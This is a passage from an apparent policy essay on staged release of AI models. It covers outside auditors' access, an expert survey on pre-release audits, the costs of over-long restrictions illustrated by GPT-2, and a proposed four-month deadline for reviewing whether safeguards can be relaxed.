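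Outside testers often can't get the access they need. OpenAI's partners on GPT-2 had to negotiate extensively, and an organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill may hesitate to publish bad news. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, so that auditors needn't fear losing it after an unflattering report. Solaiman and colleagues suggest vetting researchers once, then letting them work on several models under the same terms.

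Testing an older model should also be easier than testing a new one. Anyone can download the open-weight model, and the developer has less to lose by giving outsiders an unfiltered version of a model it has already replaced. Experts broadly support outside testing in general. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts, and 62% to 87% of them, depending on the risk, agreed that independent audits before release would reduce it. Nearly all of them thought such audits were feasible. However, the survey assumed competent regulators and legally required audits, and only about 8% of the experts worked in industry. If a developer can't find an independent tester, it should go no further than vetted access.

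*Keeping restrictions too long also harms people.* Saxe makes this argument about software makers that can't check their own code, and it also applies to biologists whose work is blocked. The Brown students made a similar argument in 2019, when they published their copy of GPT-2 partly because they considered large language models the best tools for recognising machine-written text. OpenAI had already partly solved that problem in May by publishing about 250,000 text samples from each version of GPT-2, including those it was still withholding, so researchers could build detectors without the weights.

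The combined rule treats these losses as part of Benefit, and vetted access reduces them early. Thinking Machines Lab warns that the stages must also move fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant. A developer has little reason to hurry if its own customers aren't complaining, so the schedule should include a deadline, and the export rules' four months would be reasonable. If an outside researcher or customer submits credible evidence that a safeguard meets the conditions for being relaxed, the developer would have four months to test the claim and then either start the waiting period or publish its reasons for refusing.
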